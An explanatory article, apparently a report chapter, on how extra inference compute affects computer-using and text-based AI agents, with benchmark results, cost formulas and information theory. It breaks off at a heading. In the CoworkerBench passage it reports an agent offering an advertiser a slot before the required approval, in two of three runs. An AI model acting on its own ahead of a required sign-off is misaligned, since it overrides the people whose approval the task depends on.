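# Does more inference compute help AI agents that must see and act?

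## Inference compute and the loop of seeing and acting

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it does a task. Users can increase it by letting a language model write more reasoning before it answers, or by running the model several times on the same question. On mathematics and science questions, more inference compute usually raises the score, often log-linearly, with each doubling adding about the same number of percentage points. An agent is a model running in a loop. It receives an image of a screen or a scene, chooses an action, receives a new image and continues. Results from 2026 on giving agents extra compute include large gains, no gain and some losses.

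Google's developer guide gives a competition problem as an example of a task worth a lot of reasoning: find the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. The two numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56, which leaves only b = 21 and b = 49, and the answer is 70. The problem statement contains all the information the solver needs. More reasoning gives a model more chances to find the trick and check the arithmetic.

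Saving a document under a new name in an unfamiliar program is easier for a person, but the prompt does not contain the information the agent needs. The agent has to open a menu to read its entries, and open the "Save As" dialog to see the fields to fill in. In one run recorded with *cua-speedrun*, a platform for timing agents that operate desktop computers (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the agent opened the dialog but received a screenshot taken too early to show it. It saw the dialog only in a second screenshot, which it requested 5.8 seconds later. Reasoning over the early screenshot could have produced a good guess about the dialog, since models have learned about many programs, but the agent would still have needed a later screenshot to confirm it.

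### Tokens, effort and the harness

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and images are converted into tokens too. OpenAI distinguishes input tokens, which the model reads, from output tokens, which it writes. A model can also produce reasoning tokens before its visible answer, and OpenAI bills these as output. A single problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Reasoning effort is a setting that makes a model produce more or fewer of them. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and most models offer only some of these.

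A model can't take a screenshot or press a key by itself. It relies on a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes or history, and carries out its actions. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Harness Effect* that the harness also determines how much text goes into every call to the model, and therefore most of the cost. They work for Writer, a company that sells such a harness, so their product comparisons deserve some caution, but their cost formulas are ordinary bookkeeping.

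The questions in a static benchmark contain everything the model needs and do not change while it works. In an interactive task, each action changes what the agent sees next, so the harness has to call the model more times. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested several designs of tool-using agent on small Llama models, now old, and found that the agents made about nine times as many model calls per request as a model that reasoned straight through to an answer.

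### The loop in symbols

Researchers often describe an interactive task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a scheme for decisions by an agent that never sees the whole situation. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive desktop chores, sets out the scheme for computer use. It has five parts:

- The state sₜ is everything true of the computer at step t, including files on disk and the entries of menus that the agent has not yet opened.
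- The observation oₜ is what the agent receives, usually a screenshot, sometimes with a text listing of the elements on the screen.
- The action aₜ is a click, a keystroke, a scroll or the like.
- The transition function T gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).
- The success test R assigns a reward, typically 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

The model chooses each action based on its earlier observations and actions, or on as many of them as the harness keeps. The run ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit. A static question is the special case in which one observation contains all the relevant state and the only action is to answer.

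OSWorld, the best-known desktop benchmark, follows this scheme closely. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction in plain language, a saved copy of a virtual computer from which every run starts, and a script that inspects the computer's final state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

Tasks vary widely in how much of the state is hidden. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld from the research group XLANG Lab, spreads the necessary facts over files, web services and old records. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must follow a tutorial document, work out the correct amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and respond to a new email that arrives midway and changes the claim's requirements. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with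 roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7, at its maximum reasoning setting, averaged 318 tool calls per task, while tasks in the original needed about 30.

How success is measured also matters more on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* awards partial credit through an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and in June 2026 its best agent fully completed 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% in partial credit. Later models do much better, with Aggarwal and colleagues measuring 76.9% partial credit for GPT-6 Astra on a selection of 52 tasks. But a gain in either the success rate or the partial-credit score may not appear in the other.

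### Three ways to spend compute

An agent can use more inference compute by reasoning more at each step, taking more steps, or making more attempts at the whole task. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared versions of these on web tasks with a single small model. They increased reasoning per step by prompting the agent to wait and think again before it acted. To increase the number of steps, they asked the agent to check again after it declared the task finished, which often sent it back to the page. They also had the agent propose three, five or seven candidate actions at each step and took a majority vote. Voting repeats each decision within a single run rather than restarting the whole task.

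The three ways multiply into a simple identity:

total tokens = attempts × steps per attempt × average tokens per step

Suppose an agent makes one attempt of 30 steps and produces or receives 2,000 new tokens at each step. The total is 1 × 30 × 2,000 = 60,000 tokens. Doubling any one factor raises the total to 120,000, but the effect depends on which factor is doubled. Two attempts give the agent a second chance, if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Sixty steps let it look at more screens and give it more room to undo mistakes. Four thousand tokens per step let it deliberate longer over the same screens.

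Experimenters can also vary how much history the agent's prompt includes. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested small models with step limits of 15, 50 and 100, and separately varied the number of past screenshots in the prompt from none to eight. Adding screenshots increases the tokens per step without adding any reasoning. Readers therefore need to know which factor increased to interpret a report that an agent received "more compute".

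### Why long runs cost more than their length suggests

The example above counted only new tokens. Most models keep no memory between calls, so a simple harness sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds t tokens, the model reads about t tokens at step 1, 2t at step 2 and kt at step k. Over n steps the input comes to

t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of n, as *Agentic Context Management* (2026) sets out. With 2,000 tokens per step, a 30-step run reads 930,000 tokens and a 60-step run reads 3.66 million. Twice the steps cost nearly four times as much. The identity still holds, but its last factor has changed along with the number of steps: average input per step rises from 31,000 tokens to 61,000. Going from 30 steps to 318, the gap between the two versions of OSWorld, would multiply the input by about 109.

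Harness designers have two main ways to reduce input costs. The first is to cap the history. Shen and colleagues kept only the three most recent observations and the list of past actions. A fixed cap of W tokens per step limits total input over n steps to at most n · W, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the agent may lose something it saw earlier. The second is caching, where the provider stores the work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charges less for reading it again. Ali and colleagues put the discounted rate at about a tenth of the normal price. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the average price falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the list price. Caching makes the input much cheaper, but its cost still grows with the number of steps in the same way.

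Most of the tokens are still input. Ali and colleagues cite a ratio of nearly 100 input tokens to one output token for agents in commercial use, and *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) counts both kinds for this reason. A comparison that counts only output tokens can miss most of the tokens a run uses.

### What an effort setting changes

Many experiments on agents vary compute through the effort setting because it is the control that providers offer, but it is an imperfect measure of compute. In *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and notes that lower effort also means fewer tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before returning to the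 user. The setting therefore changes at least two factors of the identity at once.

More reasoning effort can raise or lower the number of model calls and the cost of a task. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level. Between low and xhigh, the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24. Input charges made up $0.43 of the $0.97 increase, so much of the extra money went on rereading a longer history. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much without reasoning.

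Aggarwal and colleagues found a case in which more effort shortened the run on desktop tasks. They tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 OSWorld tasks, using the same harness at each effort setting.

| Average per task | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| Tokens written | 1,598 | 4,125 |
| Tokens written per step | 29 | 127 |
| Time | 492 s | 268 s |
| Score (partial credit) | 33.6% | 57.6% |

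At low effort, the agent repeated actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. At medium effort, it wrote over four times as much per step but took far fewer steps and finished in little more than half the time. Whether medium effort used more compute depends on the unit. The medium-effort agent wrote more tokens overall but took less time. If the harness had resent the full history at each step, and every step had added the same amount, the low-effort agent would have read nearly three times as much as the medium-effort one. More reasoning before an action also usually means a longer wait, which matters when the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

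More effort can lower an agent's score when its steps are limited. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between several agents working on computers, allowed 20 steps per round. Raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models, left four unchanged and cut the pass rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 13.5% to 3.0%. That model fell into repetitive loops and ran out of steps in 92% of the rounds it failed. Across the ten models, those that wrote more reasoning tended to score lower, although raising effort within a single model usually helped or made no difference. Comparing different models therefore cannot show how extra compute affects any one of them.

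More effort can appear to help or hurt the same model, depending on the harness. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna from low to medium effort on OSWorld, its score rose from 61.8% to 75.6% under a direct connection to the model, but fell from 75.6% to 67.6% under Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

### How large a difference has to be

That eight-point fall may be chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, and treat each task as an independent draw. The standard error, which measures the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate on an endless supply of similar tasks, is

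SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate of 25% on 36 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/36) ≈ 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 11% to 39%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. If two such agents are tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √2 times as large, about 10 points.

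With 50 tasks, the two Codex scores each have a standard error of up to 6 or 7 points, so the eight-point gap between them is weak evidence of harm. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 24-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

Running both settings on the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because task difficulty then affects both scores alike. The standard error of the difference then depends on how many tasks changed outcome. When Sun and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on 89 terminal tasks, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. The net loss is 3 tasks, or 3.4 points, with a standard error of about √(8 + 5)/89, or 4 points. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks once per setting, and their repeated runs on another benchmark showed reversals at about the rate expected by chance.

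GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% on the 50 OSWorld tasks, with a spread of 1.8 points over five runs. That spread measures only how much the agent's score varies on those 50 tasks, and leaves out how it would change on 50 others. For 50 tasks drawn at random, the formula gives an error of up to 4 points for a single run at that score.

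## How success grows with compute on fixed problems and text-based tasks

Two lines of work drew attention to inference compute in 2024. In *Large Language Monkeys*, researchers ran language models tens, hundreds or thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best solution, which suits problems whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that in both cases, results plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis look close to a straight line, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%.

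A much costlier test followed in December 2024, when ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning contests, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two levels of compute, 172-fold apart. On 100 non-public puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher. The cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. The 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, and each added roughly 1.6 percentage points on average.

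OpenAI's o3 preview took 6 samples per puzzle at the lower compute setting and 1,024 at the higher one. Dividing the token counts by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

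Later results have surpassed these scores. ARC Prize thought at the time that o3 might score under 30% on a successor test, ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in this year's contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. The winning entries run offline, so they do not call the large commercial models. However, scores still typically level off as reasoning time grows, according to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*, which connects each model's results at different reasoning levels.

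### Seven benchmarks under one set of rules

Where a model's success levels off depends heavily on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing data on two cyber benchmarks, one with ten models and one with five, for a total of twelve models.

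In the main experiment each model kept a single effort setting (high for OpenAI's models, xhigh for Anthropic's) and could write up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The researchers varied the length of the run instead, and they used three simple techniques to make long runs possible:

- They set budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, counting input, output and reasoning. The cyber runs went up to 100 million.
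- When the running history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older turns with a summary written by the model. This technique, context compaction, lets a run go on past the length of text that a model can read at once.
- The agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A separate model ended the run if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

Each model ran ten times on each task. In five of those runs, the agent saw after every submission whether its answer was correct or, on the one benchmark with partial credit, how many points it had earned. In the other five, it saw only that the harness had saved its answer.

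| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain over usual budget | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
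| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations, partial credit) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | all 10 |
| The Last Ones (one long cyber exercise, partial credit) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

When the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

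The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because their starting budgets were already large. TerminalBench gained its 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, which is less than half a doubling. That is about 2.8 points per doubling, compared with 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 3.5 on FrontierMath. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench stayed nearly flat, gaining 0.3 points over more than nine doublings. FrontierMath's gain is uncertain because each of its twelve tasks is worth more than eight points, and the gain varied widely between models.

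Some of the benefit of more compute came from letting the agent submit more than one answer. Scores rose from the first submission to their highest level by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.2 on HealthBench (converted to pass or fail), 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points if the agent was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 if it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, although agents on TerminalBench needed only 5 submissions with feedback to reach 90% of the gain, compared with 14 without.

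In these scores, a run counts as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A user who receives only one final answer would therefore benefit less than the curves suggest.

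McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget across ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This measure ignores how a user would identify the successful run. Splitting raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, again scored as pass or fail. It added less than three percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and about six on TerminalBench. In these three benchmarks, the agent works in an environment that keeps its state between steps, and a short run may end before the agent has made much progress. Ten short runs began to outperform a single long one at a total of 23 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with roughly 23,000 on HealthBench. For three of the newest models, splitting the budget on FrontierMath made results worse.

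AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, shows the clearest log-linear pattern. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. The pattern does not hold for every model and task set. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a 2026 test of two unnamed models, one of which gained negligibly from a much larger budget on Cybench, a public cyber benchmark.

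### Why the curve is nearly straight

A simple model accounts for both the straight line and the plateau. Suppose an agent solves task i once its run has used κᵢ tokens, and fails at any smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves on this basis, giving a run no credit before its first correct answer and full credit from then on. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then the share of tasks whose threshold is no higher than t:

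S(t) = (number of tasks with κᵢ ≤ t) / (number of tasks)

Now suppose that a share u of the tasks has no finite threshold, because the agent would fail them however long it ran. Let the thresholds of the remaining tasks lie evenly on a logarithmic scale between a and b tokens. For any budget between a and b,

S(t) = (1 − u) · log(t/a) / log(b/a)

This is a straight line in log t. Each doubling of the budget adds (1 − u) · log 2 / log(b/a) until b, after which the curve stays at 1 − u. If thresholds run from a = 10,000 tokens to b = 10.24 million (ten doublings) and the agent can never solve a fifth of the tasks (u = 0.2), each doubling adds 8 percentage points. The score is 24% at 80,000 tokens and reaches its maximum of 80% at 10.24 million.

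Real thresholds are probably not spaced so evenly. If they cluster around a middle value in a bell curve on the log scale, success follows an S-shaped curve. If every task is solvable, the slope at 20% and 80% success is still about 70% of the slope at the center, so the curve looks nearly straight between those points. This fits the range that Forethought describes for the 2024 results.

The model also assumes a sharp threshold for each task, but a real agent may need 2 million tokens on one run and 3 million on the next. Averaging over tasks still gives a nearly straight line if that variation is small compared with the differences between tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al., ICML 2026) found that it is small in two agent evaluations, where the logarithm of the tokens needed for success varies within a narrow range for each task. The full evaluation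 takes 5 runs on each of 107 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens. Fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models.

Averaging may partly explain the narrow range. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and the number of tokens per step varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its mean. The standard deviation of the total is then only 10% of its mean, because long and short steps largely cancel out. About 80% of successful runs would finish within 13% of the average length. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reaches a compatible result by modeling reasoning mathematically as a series of required skills. In that model, success goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain over a narrow range of log tokens.

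Repeated attempts scale differently from longer runs. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, coverage reaches 10% after 11 attempts and 90% after about 230, so even on a single task that increase takes about twenty times as much compute. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore treat longer runs and repeated attempts as distinct kinds of scaling, even though both can produce a smooth curve on average.

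The thresholds differ widely because tasks differ in size. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens required grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If a benchmark's tasks ranged from one minute to 20 hours of human work, a 1,200-fold range, the longest would need about 140 to 1,200 times as many tokens as the shortest on this trend. Tasks scatter considerably around the trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields.

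Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. A benchmark curve can be log-linear almost entirely because larger tasks need more compute. Each larger budget lets the agent finish another group of longer tasks, while extra tokens do nothing for the short tasks it has already solved. The slope therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the model, so the same model can have a steep curve on one benchmark and a flat one on another.

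A plateau can have more than one cause. The agent may lack some knowledge or skill, in which case no amount of compute will let that model solve the remaining tasks. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that between 92% and 100% of unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, with budget left over. But time limits, step limits and poor handling of long histories can also flatten a curve, in which case a better harness would raise it. A new model can also make a previously impossible task solvable with enough compute. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on every benchmark that the researchers analyzed in this way, and usually solved them more consistently, but they reduced token use less regularly. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks the next model would solve.

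### Office work and programming without a screen

Agents that work through text can gain from a higher effort setting as well as from a longer run. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent into a simulated organization for one working day, where it handles mail, chat, calendars and files and deals with coworkers played by another language model. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 60 occupations, and a run passes only if the agent meets every requirement of its task. The applications imitate familiar workplace software, but the agent uses them through tools rather than a graphical interface, so the results measure office work without the visual part of using a computer.

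Barres and colleagues ran nine models at two effort levels, three times per task. From low to maximum effort, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rose by 26.3 points, from about 20% to 47%, while its cost per run rose from $0.33 to $2.55. That is a gain of about 9 points per doubling of cost. The success rate of OpenAI's Astra 6.2 rose by 13.5 points, from about 55% to 68%, while its cost per run rose from $0.43 to $2.28, a gain of about 5.6 points per doubling.

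The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, too little to rule out chance in a test of this size. For some of them, the higher setting raised spending only slightly, as with DeepSeek 4.1, which went from 6 cents a run to 9. But Fable 5.2 cost about seven times as much at maximum effort and gained 8.7 points. In general, the models whose reasoning grew most also gained most. Across different models, though, more reasoning was not associated with a higher pass rate. Astra 6.2 wrote an average of six reasoning tokens per run at low effort and still passed more often than most models at their highest setting.

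Across the nine models, extra reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director and must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager approves it. Astra 6.2 at maximum effort made the offer too early in two of its three runs.

Programming results are similarly uneven between models. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026), a test published by the Ruby on Rails web-development project, gave coding agents 20 feature requests for an existing application. Each agent tried each request three times, first at its default effort and then at the highest available.

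| Model | Success rate, default → highest effort | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 |
| Grok 4.6 | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
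| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |

With 60 runs per setting, the standard error of a difference can reach about 9 points if the runs are independent. GPT-5.6 Luna's gain is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's is about two standard errors, and the evidence for the other models is weaker. The highest level multiplied reasoning tokens per step by about three to eight for OpenAI's models, but added only about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Gemini's lower score is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of more reasoning.

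Fable 5.1 is a better example of extra compute bringing no improvement. At maximum effort, it cost twice as much and took twice as long, but it solved the same number of runs and failed the same requests on the same checks as before. Luna's improvement came with a change in how it worked. At its default setting, it took 19 steps per run and guessed. At maximum effort, it took 90 steps and ran the application's test suite five times as often, which gave it far more information about its mistakes.

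### Conditions that favor extra compute

In all of these tasks, the model can read its input directly. Exam questions, program code, error messages and emails are text, and language models usually receive the ARC-AGI-1 grids as rows of numbers. The model may misunderstand what it reads, but it does not first have to identify words or the positions of objects in an image.

The environment also pauses while the model reasons, or at least does not penalize long reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each model call and repeated any run that exceeded the limit. In CoworkerBench, each turn takes 30 simulated seconds no matter how long the model reasons, so an agent can miss a deadline by taking too many turns but not by reasoning too long within a turn.

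Mistakes also usually do little harm. A coding agent can edit a faulty program and run it again, and McFadyen and colleagues tolerated hundreds of wrong answers. CoworkerBench is a partial exception, because a coworker or customer may act on a message before the agent corrects it. Extra reasoning helped least on that benchmark's requirements to hold back.

Finally, the agent can often check its own work. For this reason, AISI expects extra compute to help most in fields such as code, cyber tasks and mathematics, and less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) isolates the effect of feedback on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. When the token budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the pass rate rose from 60.0% to 73.3% with reasoning alone and stayed near 80% with independent attempts. It rose from 57.8% to 93.3% when the agent tried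 a solution, saw the result and revised it. At 20,000 tokens, the methods with feedback had pass rates of at least 97.8%, while the other two had leveled off well below 100%.

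## What reasoning cannot supply without a new observation

Between two observations, an agent has only what it has already seen and what it learned in training. Reasoning can draw conclusions from this information, but it can't add a fact about the hidden part of the state, such as the contents of an unopened menu. Taking another step can add one, because the agent then gets a new observation. If an agent fails because it lacks a fact, more steps may help where more reasoning per step does not.

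### A file in one of eight folders

Suppose that, given everything an agent has seen or learned, a file is equally likely to be in any of eight folders. The agent's first guess is right with probability 1/8. Reasoning for ten thousand tokens doesn't change that probability, and neither does taking a majority vote among many guesses. Each folder the agent opens without finding the file rules out one option, so after k such folders its next guess is right with probability 1/(8 − k). The agent finds the file after opening 4.5 folders on average, and eight at most.

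Information theory has a general form of this argument. Let W be the hidden fact (here, the number of the folder), X everything the model has to go on, including its training, and Y whatever it produces from X. The mutual information between X and W is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W:

I(X;W) = H(W) − H(W|X)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and for eight equally likely folders it is log₂ 8 = 3. The data-processing inequality is

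I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The inequality means that a model can't increase its information about W by processing what it already has. This includes random processing, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes, so drawing more samples doesn't add information about W either. In the folder example, I(X;W) is zero, so the guess Y is independent of W and has a 1/8 chance of being right, whatever method produces it.

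A new observation O adds a term:

I(X,O;W) = I(X;W) + I(O;W|X)

The added term is the information that O gives beyond X. It is never negative, but its size depends on the action. Opening the first folder gives about 0.54 bits on average, and reopening a folder that was empty gives none. A search by file name that returns the location gives all 3 bits. Reasoning can therefore help indirectly, by leading the agent to search instead of opening the first folder.

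### Facts that the agent has but has not used

The inequality doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. Suppose the folders are numbered 0 to 7, and a note on the screen gives the file's folder number as the remainder when 12,345 is divided by 8. The note contains the 3 bits needed to identify the folder, but a model that skips the division has only a 1/8 chance of choosing correctly. With a few tokens of arithmetic, it can work out that the file is in folder 1.

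Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure for such cases. It compares how well a limited set V of predictors can predict W with and without X:

I_V(X→W) = H_V(W|∅) − H_V(W|X)

Here H_V is the lowest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that any predictor in V can reach. The main example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so in the classical sense it contains as much information as the plain text. A reader without that computation gets almost nothing from it. If t is the decryption function, then I_V(t(X)→W) > I_V(X→W) ≈ 0, and in this sense computation creates usable information.

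An agent may have overlooked an error message, forgotten a number from ten steps earlier, or failed to apply what it knows about similar programs. In each case, more reasoning can raise its success rate without a new observation. The inequality alone therefore doesn't determine how much an agent will gain from extra reasoning. That depends on how often it fails because it lacks facts and how often because it doesn't use the facts it has.

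### An early comparison on web tasks

*Thinking vs. Doing*, by Shen and colleagues, compares the two ways of using inference compute. Their agent ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and attempted 62 randomly chosen tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of a shop, a forum, a code repository and similar websites. Runs could last up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six. The agent received each page as text with numbered elements, plus a labeled screenshot. It clicked an element by giving its number, so it didn't have to work out pixel coordinates.

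The agent's success rate was 14.76% when it acted without reasoning and 23.81% when it reasoned before each action, averaged over three runs. Reasoning helped the agent make better use of what was already on each page, but it revealed nothing new there. When the prompt also had the agent list subtasks and verify its entries, the success rate was 23.33%.

Starting from 23.81%, the researchers then compared three ways of adding compute.

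| Method | Applied once | With more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Check again after declaring the task finished | 26.14% | at least 28% |
| Wait and think again before acting | 24.81% | levels off near 26% |
| Vote among candidate actions at each step | 25.03% | smallest gain, highest cost |

Forced thinking changed the agent's action only 15% of the time, and mostly just reordered subtasks. Checking again changed the action about 25% of the time. In one run, the agent had stopped because the address book displayed the right address. When prompted to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address and clicked the button for that.

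The cause of that mistake was already visible, so the agent caught it by reasoning a second time, before any new observation arrived. Re-checking combines more reasoning with more steps, and the experiment does not cleanly separate them. The differences are also small. In a run of 62 tasks, one task equals 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between any two methods applied once. A score of 28% means two or three more solved tasks than the baseline.

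With too many re-checks, the agent sometimes abandoned a correct answer and did worse on map tasks, and overall success fell at the highest level of re-checking. Combining one re-check with voting gave a success rate of 27.36%, and the gain was about the sum of the two separate gains. Combining one re-check with forced thinking gave 26.33%, hardly more than re-checking alone.

A re-check extends a run only at its end. To get an agent that explores throughout, Shen and colleagues trained the model with a method called test-time interaction. The model attempts many practice tasks, a larger model judges which runs succeeded, and training makes the actions in the successful runs more likely. The step limit rises during training from 10 to 20 and then 30. In trials with fixed limits, an agent trained with 5 steps learned to stop too early, and one trained with 20 learned slowly because it at first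 treated clicking random links as a way to succeed.

Training with a rising step limit raised the model's score from 55.8% to 64.8% on WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on real websites, and from 18.3% to 26.1% on all 812 WebArena tasks. These gains include the benefit of practice. The same training with a fixed limit of 10 steps reached 59.1% and 23.8%, so the rising limit added 5.7 and 2.3 points over that. With a fixed limit of 30 steps, the scores were 45.2% on WebVoyager, well below the untrained model's, and 19.0% on WebArena. As runs grew longer under the rising limit, the agent wrote less reasoning per step.

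The benefit depended on the website. On a recipe site, where the agent had to look through many listings, success rose from 25.7% to 57.1%. On GitHub, which was already familiar to the model, success fell from 54.8% to 45.2%, partly because the agent left for a search engine. In another failure, the agent submitted a 2021 code repository for a task that required one from 2022, even though it had just noted the mismatch.

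These are early results on one small model. Even after training, it scored far below the best WebArena agent of the time, which scored 61.7%. A stronger model may check its work without a reminder, in which case the prompt would help less.

### More steps with larger models

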